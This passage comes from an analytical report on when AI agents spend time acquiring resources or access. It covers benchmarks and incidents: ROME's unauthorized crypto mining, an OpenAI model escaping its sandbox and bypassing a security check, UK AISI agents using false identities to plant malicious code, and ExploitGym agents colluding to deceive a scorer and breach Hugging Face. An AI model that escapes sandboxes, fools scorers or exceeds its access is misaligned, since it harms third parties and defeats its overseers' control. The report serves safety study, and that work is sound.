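| Zhang, Han and colleagues | Receiving personal data the task doesn't strictly need | 6.8–52% | At most 6 steps |

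The tests also use different models, so the table doesn't rank the tests by how much temptation they offer. All three use short tasks, and none includes an acquisition that takes an hour and brings benefits over a day.

### Investments that pay off later

Games and simulated markets include investments with delayed returns, and they usually let the agent invest without breaking any rule. In *Factorio Learning Environment*, Hopkins, Bakler and Khan (2025) had six models play Factorio, a computer game about building factories. In each run, the agent had 5,000 steps to build the largest factory it could. Agents could spend materials on research, which slows production at first but unlocks better machines.

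Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently invested in research. It unlocked electric mining drills around step 3,000, and its score then rose from about 200,000 to 300,000. The other models tended to pursue short-term goals. Gemini 2.0, for example, spent about 100 steps making more than 300 wooden chests by hand.

Hopkins and colleagues attribute the higher score to the drills, but the size of the benefit is unclear. The score counts everything the factory has produced, so it would have kept rising without the drills. It rose by 100,000 over the last 2,000 steps, or 50 points per step, which is less than the average of 67 over the first 3,000. A fair test would compare this run with one in which the same model did no research. The drills had 2,000 steps to make up for what the research used, and would have had 4,000 if the agent had unlocked them by step 1,000. But the agent may not have been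 able to build a factory that could support the research any sooner.

These models are now old, but *SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) found a similar weakness in newer ones, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In its trading game, players exchange resources, turn them into other goods and bid for assets that raise production in later turns. Only final holdings count, so, as in *Cookie Clicker*, a player should buy productive assets early or not at all.

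Feng and colleagues describe a pattern in which an agent saves its resources and makes a defensible choice each turn, but buys too few productive assets early in the game. It then reaches the final turns with little capacity to produce points. They illustrate this with a representative game but don't report how often it happens.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports the same kind of error in a simulated labour market, where agents can bid for work now or train to become better at it. Agents that reason only one period ahead bid too often and train too little. This suggests that the error comes partly from how far ahead an agent looks, and that agents that plan further ahead might invest more.

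In all three simulations, agents that get the timing wrong invest too late or not at all. The simulations give agents few chances to invest too much, because they last long enough for early investment to be a good strategy. An agent that always bought the best available machine would do well in a long simulation but waste an hour on a ninety-minute job. Identifying such agents would require short tasks in which the right choice is to acquire nothing.

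Agents in PrivacyPeek took more than they needed when doing so was effortless, while agents in the games passed up investments that required a sacrifice first. Both results would follow if agents gave too much weight to immediate effort or sacrifice and too little to later savings. Agents would then need a horizon longer than the break-even horizon before they made a slow acquisition. This is only a hypothesis, because the tests differ in many other ways.

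### Ambiguous instructions, test awareness and role-play

An agent that takes a shortcut may have misunderstood its instructions. Researchers who re-examined earlier experiments on AI models resisting shutdown traced much of the resistance to ambiguous instructions. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues therefore documented the official procedure clearly and made ambiguity one of the factors they varied. Vague wording raised the shortcut rate by 4.8 percentage points. Blocking the official route had a larger effect, which ambiguity can't explain because that version kept the explicit rule.

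Zhang, Han and colleagues defined what each task required before testing any model, and checked that the narrow request was sufficient. The agents didn't see this definition, so some may not have known that they should collect as little as possible. Adding a privacy instruction to the prompt lowered the rate from 20.6% to 11.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 48.2% to 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In all five models that received the instruction, the rate stayed above half its original level. Unclear expectations therefore explain some of the behaviour, but probably not most of it.

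The objection is harder to answer for AuthorizationBench, which tests whether agents can infer the limits of an ordinary request, because reasonable people may disagree about some of those limits. The researchers reduce this problem by starting from cases in which an outside source had already judged that the agent overstepped, and by providing a user who can answer questions. Two reviewers examined 35 of the 286 tasks and found nearly all 35 well designed.

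A model may also behave better if it suspects a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched the agents' messages and readable reasoning for signs of suspicion and found 11 clear cases in 1,680 runs. The agent did not take the shortcut in ten of them. In the other, Gemini 3.1 Pro considered that it might be in a security exercise and took the shortcut anyway. Some models' reasoning is encrypted, and an agent can suspect a test without writing it down, so 11 is a minimum. Kanchi likewise acknowledges that Claude Opus 5.5's perfect record may partly reflect awareness of being tested. If suspicion makes agents more careful, these experiments understate how often they would take shortcuts in real work.

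Role-play could have the opposite effect, because a model that reads a dramatic story about an AI facing replacement may act out the part it thinks fits the story. *Instrumental Choices* avoids this by using ordinary office problems and putting the temptation in files and tools that the agent finds as it works. Kanchi's experiment is more open to this objection because its agents receive a formula that rewards them for another agent's failure, and they may treat the task as a game in which obstructing an opponent is a normal move. In 88% of interference cases in the release setting, the agent's reasoning mentioned the reward formula or its standing relative to the other agent. This shows that the reward influenced the agents, but not that they would interfere with a colleague's work without a scoring rule.

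Factorio and the trading game are openly games, so role-play is part of the task. It is unclear whether skill at investing in them carries over to work. An agent that neglects research in Factorio may still recognise that a six-hour job needs a faster machine, because the saving is much easier to calculate.

### An experiment that changes only the remaining work

Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest studying how overstepping varies with task length, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also call for longer tasks. Making tasks longer would not be enough by itself, because long tasks usually contain more steps, obstacles and chances to find a shortcut, any of which might lead an agent to acquire more.

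A cleaner experiment would give every agent the same records to merge, the same tools and the same offer of a faster machine, and vary only the processing time left on the current machine. Researchers could use a simulated clock so that eight hours of processing pass in a few seconds and the agent issues the same number of commands however long the simulated processing takes. If getting the faster machine takes an hour and doubles the speed, the break-even horizon is two hours.

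An agent trying to finish as soon as possible would keep the old machine if 30 minutes or an hour of processing remained, and switch if four or eight hours remained. If agents switched equally often no matter how much processing remained, they would be acting on habit. If they began to switch only at six or eight hours, they would be undervaluing the investment, as the games suggest they do.

The experiment would need two versions, one in which the agent has permission to use the faster machine and one in which it does not. An agent that weighs time but respects rules would switch to the faster machine for long jobs only when it had permission. If an agent also began to switch without permission as jobs got longer, that would mean longer tasks make unauthorised acquisition more likely. No existing experiment has tested this. In the version without permission, the researchers would need to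 keep the risk of being stopped, and the resulting loss, the same for every job length.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the shortcut rate from 5% to 20%, researchers would need about 75 runs at each of the two lengths they compare. Detecting a smaller rise, from 5% to 10%, would take about 435 runs at each length. *Instrumental Choices* had 210 runs of each version, spread over ten models and seven tasks, so an experiment on a single model would need many more runs of that model.

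Varying the time it takes to get the machine would provide another check. If agents compare that time with the time the machine saves, then cutting it from an hour to half an hour should lower the threshold for switching from two hours of remaining work to one. If long jobs simply make agents more inclined to look for help, the threshold should stay at two hours.

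## Acquisitions seen in training, internal use and testing

AI developers have also caught agents acquiring resources outside experiments designed to tempt them. This happened during training, use by the developers' own staff, and tests of other abilities. Some attempts lasted an hour or more, at least twice as long as a whole run in *Instrumental Choices*.

### Cryptocurrency mining during ROME's training

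ROME is an open-source agent model that a team at Alibaba trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that early one morning Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like attempts to reach internal systems, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money.

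The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker. But the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals, so the team compared their times with its records of the training. The traffic coincided with episodes when an agent was using tools and running code, and the team found from the logs that the agent had started the actions itself. In one case, it had opened a connection to an outside computer that could have allowed remote access to the machine. It had also mined cryptocurrency on GPUs intended for training. The agent had not been told to take these actions, and its tasks did not require them.

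The team does not report how long the mining lasted or what it earned. The mining took processors away from training, raised the company's costs and exposed it to legal trouble. It probably did not benefit the agent's task. The team notes that the stage of training in which agents attempt tasks may last hundreds of seconds, so an agent had perhaps ten minutes to profit. At a dollar an hour, a deliberately generous assumption, ten minutes of mining would earn about 17 cents, which pays for 12 seconds of agent time at the earlier estimate of $50 an hour. The agent would also have needed a way to spend the money on its task.

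Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects the episode with instrumental convergence, since money would help an agent with almost any goal. On this reading, the agent mined to further some goal, but mining can't have been a sensible step towards finishing a ten-minute task. The agent might have misjudged its situation or had a goal that extended beyond the run, but the team quotes no reasoning from the agent that would show either.

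The mining may instead have been a by-product of training. ROME's developers used more than a million recorded runs, and a collection that large will contain some strange actions. Their training system also scores each run after it ends, so if an agent mines cryptocurrency and still completes its task, the high score may reinforce the mining along with the useful work. The agent would then mine out of habit, without expecting to gain anything.

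The team could also have misidentified the cause. An employee or intruder may have run the mining software, or a file that the agent read may have contained hidden instructions to run it. The alerts matched the agent's tool use, which makes it less likely that an employee or intruder acted separately, but hidden instructions would have produced the same match. It is also unclear which model was responsible. The team attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, but describes it in a section on collecting training data, a process in which several other models produced example runs.

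The paper is reasonable evidence that an agent took these actions without a request from the team, but it doesn't establish why. The team calls the actions "instrumental side effects", but "instrumental" suggests a means to an end and "side effects" suggests an accident. An outsider would need the logs to tell which explanation is right, and the published account does not include them.

### An hour spent publishing a result

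OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes staff use of an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. In one internal test, the model entered a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. It reduced the number of steps by finding a better way to adjust the learning rate, which controls how much the small model being trained changes at each step.

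The model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. It instead followed the contest's instructions to submit results to a public page on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The model was running in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that should have prevented this, but it spent an hour finding a way past the restriction and then published the result. Earlier models had given up on publishing.

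The hour made publication possible, which no amount of work inside the sandbox could have done. It was therefore worthwhile only if publication was worth more than an hour of running time. Publication had no value, or negative value, to the user. But if the model counted it as part of the task, leaving it out meant failing, and an hour was little to add to a long project. The model's error would then have been misunderstanding the task, which a more accurate time estimate would not have corrected.

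OpenAI withdrew the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record entries, which cut the count from 3,030 steps to 2,890, cite the model's work. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The acquisition therefore helped the model's competitors but not its user. OpenAI later paused staff access to the model because of this and similar incidents. The stopping risk q in the break-even formula covers only the current run, in which the model had already achieved what it was attempting, so only an agent that cared about later runs would have counted the pause as a loss.

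In another case, the model noticed that other systems had private solutions to its problem and tried to get them from the computers that ran the evaluation. When a security check blocked the credential it was using, the model found a way around the check. It told the user that this was its purpose, which would be a strange choice for an agent trying to lower its risk of being stopped. OpenAI doesn't report how long the attempt took or whether the model obtained the solutions.

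OpenAI then added safeguards, including a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause it. To test them, it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, after a resource the model had been using disappeared, the model began logging in to its user's other machines and tried, unsuccessfully, to get into those of other employees, "without a good reason to do so". In another, it started a second coding agent with the usual permission checks switched off to use a tool that would have worked with the checks on.

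The extra permission in the second case saved no time, but it took almost none to get. The visits to other machines are harder to classify because they could have been aimless exploration or a search for the missing resource, which had some chance of saving time.

OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and that training a model to remember them kept it within its limits for longer. An agent on a long task may make an unauthorised acquisition because the acquisition would save a lot of the remaining work, or because the agent has forgotten the rule against it by that point in the run. A comparison of long and short tasks would mix these two effects unless the researchers repeated the rule just before the agent chose.

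### UK AISI's 122 test runs

The longest attempt of the three cases took place at UK AISI. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), seven models attempted a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
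|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project to gain access to its target. It opened accounts under false identities and tried to deceive the project's maintainers. Willison (2026) describes a timeline from UK AISI's technical report that covers 34.5 hours of this run, though the agent did not spend all of that time on the attack.

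The agent gained nothing from the attempt because a human reviewer refused the code. It appears to have chosen the project because it mistakenly believed the project was part of the exercise. Even a successful attack would not have led to the protected data. An agent can estimate the time and risk correctly and still waste days if it is wrong about what the acquisition provides.

One agent also left accounts and files on GitHub, with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used them. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a commentary on the technical report, adds that GPT-5.6 Sol took over an account this way, using a credential that Mythos 5 had exposed during a run in which it created 145 code repositories. The later agents needed almost no up-front effort because the account was already set up. If agents can leave things for one another, an acquisition that would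 take too long to be worthwhile within any single run may become worthwhile for the next one.

The agents were active between 25 and 28 July. UK AISI noticed them when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and it ended every run within an hour of the alert. Agents that had done nothing wrong also lost their runs, which an agent weighing only the loss of its own run would overlook.

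UK AISI says its own choices partly enabled the behaviour. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. It had not specifically told them to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for downloading tools. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. That may have encouraged overstepping, as the blocked route did in *Instrumental Choices*. But the mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

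UK AISI also can't be certain when the agents understood that they were affecting the real world. An agent that believed the whole internet was part of the exercise might have thought it was using its false identities against simulated opponents. The institute's analysis of the agents' reasoning has so far found mixed evidence on this. The institute does not yet know how likely such behaviour would be in other settings.

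### Whether training teaches agents to weigh time

Training could teach an agent to weigh an acquisition's benefit against the time it takes, but only if wasted time lowers the agent's score. Suppose an agent gets the same reward for completing a task at any point within eight hours. An hour-long acquisition that raises the chance of success from 80% to 81% would then improve its average score, even if it doubled the task's length from one hour to two. The user would probably not want to wait twice as long for one percentage point. An agent trained this way would learn to persist, but it would learn the value of time only on tasks that came close to the eight-hour limit.

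The break-even horizon an agent learns can also depend on what limits its runs. In ROME's training, the longest runs continued until they reached the maximum amount of text the model could process. If that were the only limit, waiting twenty minutes for a machine to start would use up almost none of it, while twenty short commands would use up much more. The agent could learn to keep commands to a minimum and disregard waiting time, which would give it a very different break-even horizon from its user's.

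The evidence is mixed on whether current agents consider if an acquisition is worthwhile. They avoided useless shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*, which suggests that they do, but the needless permission at OpenAI and the mining at Alibaba look more like habits. Both could be true of the same model, since training may give it a general tendency to gather access on difficult tasks and enough judgement to ignore something plainly useless.

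ROME's developers responded to the mining with more training. They built tasks with security traps, such as chances to finish more conveniently by altering protected system files, and added example runs that avoided the traps. Training on these examples may make an agent safer without making it better at judging when an acquisition saves time.

In an interview released in June 2026, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, about the worry that training will accidentally produce deceptive AI systems that seek power. Shah replied that developers will use reinforcement learning on attempts of "a week or a month at most", not a year. In his written summary, the interviewer, Wiblin, gives the current maximum as a week. These figures are for single attempts at a task, and training as a whole can last much longer.

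Shah's default prediction is that a model trained this way will learn to take whatever opportunities raise its score by the end of the week. Taking over the world would require a much longer-term goal. He accepts that behaviour learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones, and says he knows of no argument that rules this out. He was giving his own view, not Google DeepMind's, in a December 2025 interview, before the 2026 incidents.

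One reply is that a week, or 168 hours, is already longer than many acquisitions take to break even. An agent that spends an hour getting a machine twice as fast breaks even two hours after it starts. A quota increase that gave the same speedup, but took an hour to request and set up and two days to arrive, would break even at 50 hours if the agent kept working while it waited and at 98 hours if it sat idle. An agent trained on week-long tasks would therefore meet many situations in which acquiring access or compute raised its score. If agents work four to eight times as fast as people, a week of running time corresponds to between 17 and 34 forty-hour weeks of human work.

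The reply is correct, but it doesn't refute Shah. He agrees that intermediate steps such as acquiring resources are useful for most goals, including harmless ones. His argument concerns power that would be useful only after the training period ends. A model that learned exactly what he predicts could still break into a machine on Monday to finish a task by Friday, but it would have no reason to keep the access afterwards.

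Mythos 5 may have left accounts behind for others as a way to solve its own task, since it offered to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, so the accounts don't necessarily contradict this. OpenAI writes that long-running models may act over hours, days or even weeks. That describes the models in use, and doesn't show that OpenAI trains them on attempts longer than a week.

### Why incident reports cannot give rates

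Calculating a rate requires the number of runs in which something happened and the number in which it could have. Alibaba's team used more than a million recorded runs but doesn't say how many contained mining. Ten such runs in a million would be a rate of one in 100,000, and a thousand would be one in 1,000. The alerts returned intermittently, which is compatible with either rate.

Incident reports also over-represent acquisitions that are easy to detect. Alibaba noticed the mining because it produced unusual network traffic, and UK AISI found its case the same way. An agent that quietly used a colleague's key to finish a job might never be noticed, and nobody writes an incident report about an authorised request that saved time. The reports are therefore weak evidence of how often acquisitions save time. OpenAI's replays have a different bias. OpenAI chose situations in which the model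 had already misbehaved, so a rate calculated from the replays would overstate the problem in ordinary use.

A count of public reports can also include the same problem more than once. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, a company that builds test environments for AI models, traces several disclosures by its customers to a single faulty test scenario. Databases compiled from news coverage add errors of their own. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor with an entry on ROME, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026). The entry includes AI-generated text, and the reason it gives for classifying the case refers to an unrelated lawsuit over a death linked to a chatbot.

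UK AISI's report includes the total number of runs, which is enough to calculate a rate for that test. Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. The 95% confidence interval would be about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent, but some agents used accounts that others had left, so the true uncertainty is larger. The five models with no recorded cases had only 44 runs between them, too few to rule out a shared rate of 5%. Neither result applies to ordinary office work, where agents have different instructions and the developers' filters are on.

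The most useful details in these reports for estimating break-even horizons are the durations, such as the hour OpenAI's model spent on publishing. They show how long some agents will spend on an acquisition, but not how much work the agents expected it to save. Developers could make those expected savings easier to estimate by reporting when each attempt began, how much of the task remained and how many similar runs included no attempt.

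## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a multi-day investment

The best-documented case of agents spending days on an acquisition comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, on agents in separate sandboxes. Some of the agents found a way to exchange messages, pooled their work and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later let three outside researchers study the agents' messages and reasoning, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

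Each ExploitGym task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve the answer, a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents and let many of them run for several days. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and never intended to release it.

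### Sixty-five hours to reach the servers

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed the approximate times:

| Time (UTC) | Hours since the board began | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 23:00 | 0 | An agent sets up the shared board |
| 9 July, early morning | About 4 | Agents have a general way to produce the answers |
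| 10 July, 09:40 | 35 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials |
| 11 July, 04:40 | 54 | The same agent obtains the first confidential data |
| 11 July, 16:00 | 65 | Another agent can run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July, 01:30 | 74.5 | Many runs end at once |
| 13 July | 97 or more | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |

First, within an hour of the board's opening message, an agent suggested a way to produce the flag for any task, and another agent later confirmed that it worked. In a short summary with the same title as the full report, Greenblatt (2026) gives the total as four hours.

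The agents held these answers back because they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their actions and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. They spent most of the next two days looking for ways to fool this scorer. That search led to the attack, because agents hoped Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked.

Hugging Face's own analysis concluded instead that the agents were trying to steal the test answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms*. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents,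 and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

The agents' motive affects the break-even calculation. Agents that could already produce the answers had little to gain from stealing them, but they could have gained a lot from information about the scorer if it worked as they imagined.

### Agents with no fallback

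ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its programs can't be exploited through the specified weakness. This was unintentional, and it left many agents with a task they couldn't complete by the permitted method. The agent that started the board had concluded that its own task was impossible before it asked the others for help. Such an agent has no permitted method to fall back on, so it would gain a chance of passing from trying another method, rather than save time.

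Time was also worth little to these agents, because an agent with a large budget and an impossible task had nothing else to do with its hours. Even a small chance of success was therefore worth the time, and one agent noted that its budget left room for exploratory research. OpenAI was paying for those hours, but in the published reasoning the agents worried about losing their chance to pass, not about the bill.

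A missing fallback can't be the whole explanation. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents and 30% had impossible tasks, at least 6,000 had no fallback, yet only about 1,200 used the board. The others may never have found it, or may have given up. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began joined in. Finding other agents already at work may have mattered a great deal, although most agents that found the board had been looking for a way to cheat, so they were not a typical sample.

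### Sharing the work

Suppose that finding a way past the scorer takes C hours of agent time in total and succeeds with probability p. If it would let N agents pass, and each pass is worth V hours, the group gains on average when

p·N·V > C

If C is 1,000 hours and V is 8 hours, an agent working only for itself could never recover the time. A group of 700 would break even if the chance of success were about 18%, with each member contributing less than an hour and a half. The group can break even because information is easy to copy. If the agents had instead acquired a faster machine, they would have had to share its processors.

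Sharing helps less when agents repeat each other's work. If all 700 agents spent ten hours on the project, they would use 7,000 hours to gain at most 5,600. One agent with a very large budget took over much of the coordination on 9 July, complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and handed out hundreds of assignments. Even so, hundreds of agents abandoned other projects on 11 July to join the attack, probably more than could be used efficiently. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, roughly 25 per participant, but this count leaves out work that never touched its systems.

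An individual agent gains much less from contributing than the group does. Suppose an hour of its work raises the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. If a pass is worth eight hours to each agent, the agent's own expected gain is 29 seconds, while the total gain across 700 agents is 5.6 hours. An agent that cared only about its own task would let the others do the work and read the result on the board.

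Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of such free-riding. Agents routinely posted discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some wrote that they wanted to help their peers. But only 21 of the 100 sampled agents gave helping others as a reason for joining the attack, and 25 were following an assignment from another agent. Many took on an open job without much deliberation. OpenAI's training for collaboration could explain this, if it taught agents to treat requests from other agents as instructions. Agents could then have joined without estimating what the group would gain.

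The agents may also have benefited from earlier practice. OpenAI reports that agents had been leaving one another notes since May, while the research model was in training. OpenAI erased the old board on 6 July, but the model may still have tended to look for one. Three hours after the new board's first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. If training had taught them to do this, some of the up-front work had been done weeks before the July runs began.

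### Experiments that could end a run

The scorer started only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped, so an agent could not observe the scorer and then use what it learned. An agent could leave a program running to report back to the others, but a fault in that program might make the agent fail its own task. Other experiments risked crashing the run. The main coordinator assigned some long-running agents to recruit volunteers that had little budget left.

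An agent that is nearly out of time and has no solution loses little if stopped (a low L), which justifies a high risk of being stopped. The recruiters made this argument themselves and also applied it to "poisoned" agents, which had already seen their flag and expected the scorer to disqualify them for it.

But an agent's remaining budget is a poor measure of L. The agent that first proposed the experiments was near the end of its run and thought its flag was more than 90% likely to be correct. It estimated that a riskier version of its experiment would help it less than 5% of the time, and that the risk of failing its task was above 10% and perhaps above 20%. It cancelled the experiment minutes before submitting. A poisoned agent with a very large budget reached the opposite conclusion. It hesitated to give up its chance of passing, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero.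 Sacrifice rational."

One agent with a small budget tried to force a restart of its own environment, and its run ended immediately. The other agents warned against repeating the test. On the evening of 9 July, seven agents stopped within five minutes while volunteers were trying another risky experiment. That was the highest number in any five-minute period for 16 hours, though Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that the experiment was the cause.

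### Bad in hindsight, and bad on the agents' beliefs

By the end of 13 July, the agents had found no general way to fool the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version of the test never examined how an agent had obtained its flag, so the answers from the first night would have passed. Everything the agents did after those first four hours to get past such a check was therefore wasted, even if the only goal was a good score.

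The poisoned agents made the worst mistake, believing their L was close to zero when the flag they had seen would have earned them a pass. One of them appears to have agreed to submit a deliberately wrong answer as part of an experiment.

To judge the decision fairly, it has to be assessed on what the agents believed at the time. Let b be an agent's probability that the scorer checks how it got the flag, and p the chance that it finds a way past the check before its run ends. If it submits at once, it passes with probability 1 − b. If it works for another c hours and then submits, it passes with probability 1 − b + b·p. Ignoring the risk of being stopped, more work is worthwhile when

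b·p·V > c

If b is 90%, p is 10% and a pass is worth 20 hours, the agent should be willing to spend up to 1.8 hours, or much longer if its spare time has no other use. If b is zero, it should submit immediately.

A high value for b was reasonable because, according to the instructions, any other method would fail, and the agents had read the ExploitGym paper as describing a check of this kind. Continuing to work was therefore sensible for an agent pursuing only a high score, although it turned out badly.

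The choice of Hugging Face is harder to defend on the same terms. Many agents had no clear idea how access would help and hoped to find something interesting. One of the attack's leading coordinators knew that another agent had already searched a relevant dataset and found nothing. The main coordinator of the earlier projects hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test but considered this unlikely, and it seemed to lose interest when the agents it sent found no connection. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as concluding that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. This is consistent with exploration that had a low p. Exploration can break even if an agent has no other use for its time, but these agents gave up other projects that may have had better prospects.

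Learning the true value of b would have been more useful to the agents than access to any server, because it would have made the rest of the work unnecessary. They tried to learn it, and wanted a volunteer's experiment to reveal whether the scorer had passed or failed that experiment. In the clearest result that Wijk and colleagues describe, the agents learned only the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

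The agents also ran out of time unexpectedly. The attack's eleven most important coordinators had all stopped by early on 12 July, many within minutes of one another and less than ten hours after agents first ran commands on the servers. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed these runs, since the agents had not discussed a shared deadline. They don't know whether the agents would have succeeded with more time.

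These calculations exclude Hugging Face's losses, which included four private code repositories and production credentials. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent did refuse to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

### Limits of the investigation

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, so they relied for much of the reading on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they can't rule out that it misled them deliberately. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk calls the AI analysis "very credulous" because the agents'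 own reasoning often swayed it.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. The report lacks the numbers that would be most useful for a break-even estimate. OpenAI withheld the size of the agents' budgets as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't calculate how much time an agent had left when it joined the attack. The 65 hours are elapsed time for the whole group, so they don't show the agents' total running time or how much any one agent used.

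The investigation also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* lists the causes OpenAI named, including persistence on tasks that seem impossible, agents adopting one another's goals, and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). These causes are plausible, but the investigators did not test them independently.

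### How alarming the case is

Cotra has also given a personal view, which she separates from those of METR and her fellow investigators. The cheating publicly known six months before the attack involved single agents editing tests or looking up answers. She thinks the attack is more than halfway from that cheating to a full AI takeover. She expects that within about six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Such an operation could then draw in more capable models and gradually take control of the company's work.

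Engadget takes a milder view, treating the incident as a failure of safeguards in a research set-up with limited protections, not as a sign that rogue agents are about to take over. OpenAI's view falls somewhere between the two. It calls the case a "warning shot for us and the world" in ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

The weak safeguards explain why the attack was possible, but not why hundreds of agents attempted it, so Engadget's point doesn't address Cotra's concern about what agents try to do. Her forecast does require a longer-term investment than the one in July, because a hidden operation would bring most of its benefits after the runs that built it had ended. Some evidence suggests that agents invest in this way. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a successor with a larger budget, and others gave up their own chances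 in order to help the group. OpenAI also reports that on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model reused material that earlier agents had left.

But nearly all of the agents' published reasoning is about passing the current test. The agents tried hard to deceive the scorer but made little effort to hide from people, as Cotra acknowledges. The case is therefore good evidence that agents will cooperate across runs for several days, but only weak evidence that they have aims that would continue after the test.

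### What carries over to a single agent

The 65 hours are a poor guide to how long a single agent would invest. An agent working alone would have had to do all the work itself, and it could not have learned from an experiment that ended its run. Wijk and colleagues believe that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached the group's results alone, though they note that this is hard to judge without further experiments.

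Individual agents still carried out some of the main steps. The agent that found the credentials also obtained the first confidential data 19 hours later. It had help from the board and may have done other things in between, but this shows that one agent can return to the same acquisition over most of a day.

In ordinary use, the closest parallel is a user who runs several agents on related work. Suppose an acquisition takes 16 hours of agent time and doubles the speed of every agent that has it. An agent working alone would need 32 hours of remaining work to break even. If 16 agents could split the acquisition so that each spent one hour on it at the same time, each would need only two hours of remaining work. This depends on splitting the acquisition, because if one agent did all 16 hours, the others would finish their two hours of work long before the access arrived.

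## Estimated break-even horizons for each kind of acquisition

Break-even horizons range from a few minutes to several days, depending mainly on what the agent acquires and how long it has to wait. The estimates below are for one agent that carries on with its fallback during any wait. If c is the agent's own effort and w is the wait, an acquisition saves time on average when

R > w + (c + q·L)/((1 − q)·p·(1 − 1/s))

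The table lists a favourable, a central and an unfavourable value for each input, in that order. The letter shows the basis for the central value: M for a measured or published figure, I for an inference from a related measurement, and A for an assumption. The low horizon combines all the favourable values, and the high horizon combines all the unfavourable ones. The loss if the run is stopped (L) is 0 hours in the favourable case, 3 in the central case and 20 in the unfavourable case.

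| Acquisition | c | w | s | p | q | Low (hours) | Central (hours) | High (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised permission request | 1, 5, 15 min (A) | 1 min, 30 min, 1 day (A) | 3, 1.5, 1.1 (A) | 95, 80, 50% (A) | 0, 0.5, 1.5% (I) | 0.04 | 0.9 | 36 |
| Credential within reach, taken without permission | 1, 3, 15 min (A) | None | 3, 1.5, 1.1 (A) | 95, 80, 50% (A) | 1, 5, 20% (A) | 0.03 | 0.8 | 120 |
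| Rented machine | 10 min, 30 min, 3.2 h (A) | None | 3.08, 1.43, 1.08 (I) | 95, 80, 35% (A) | 0, 0.5, 1.5% (I) | 0.3 | 2.2 | 140 |
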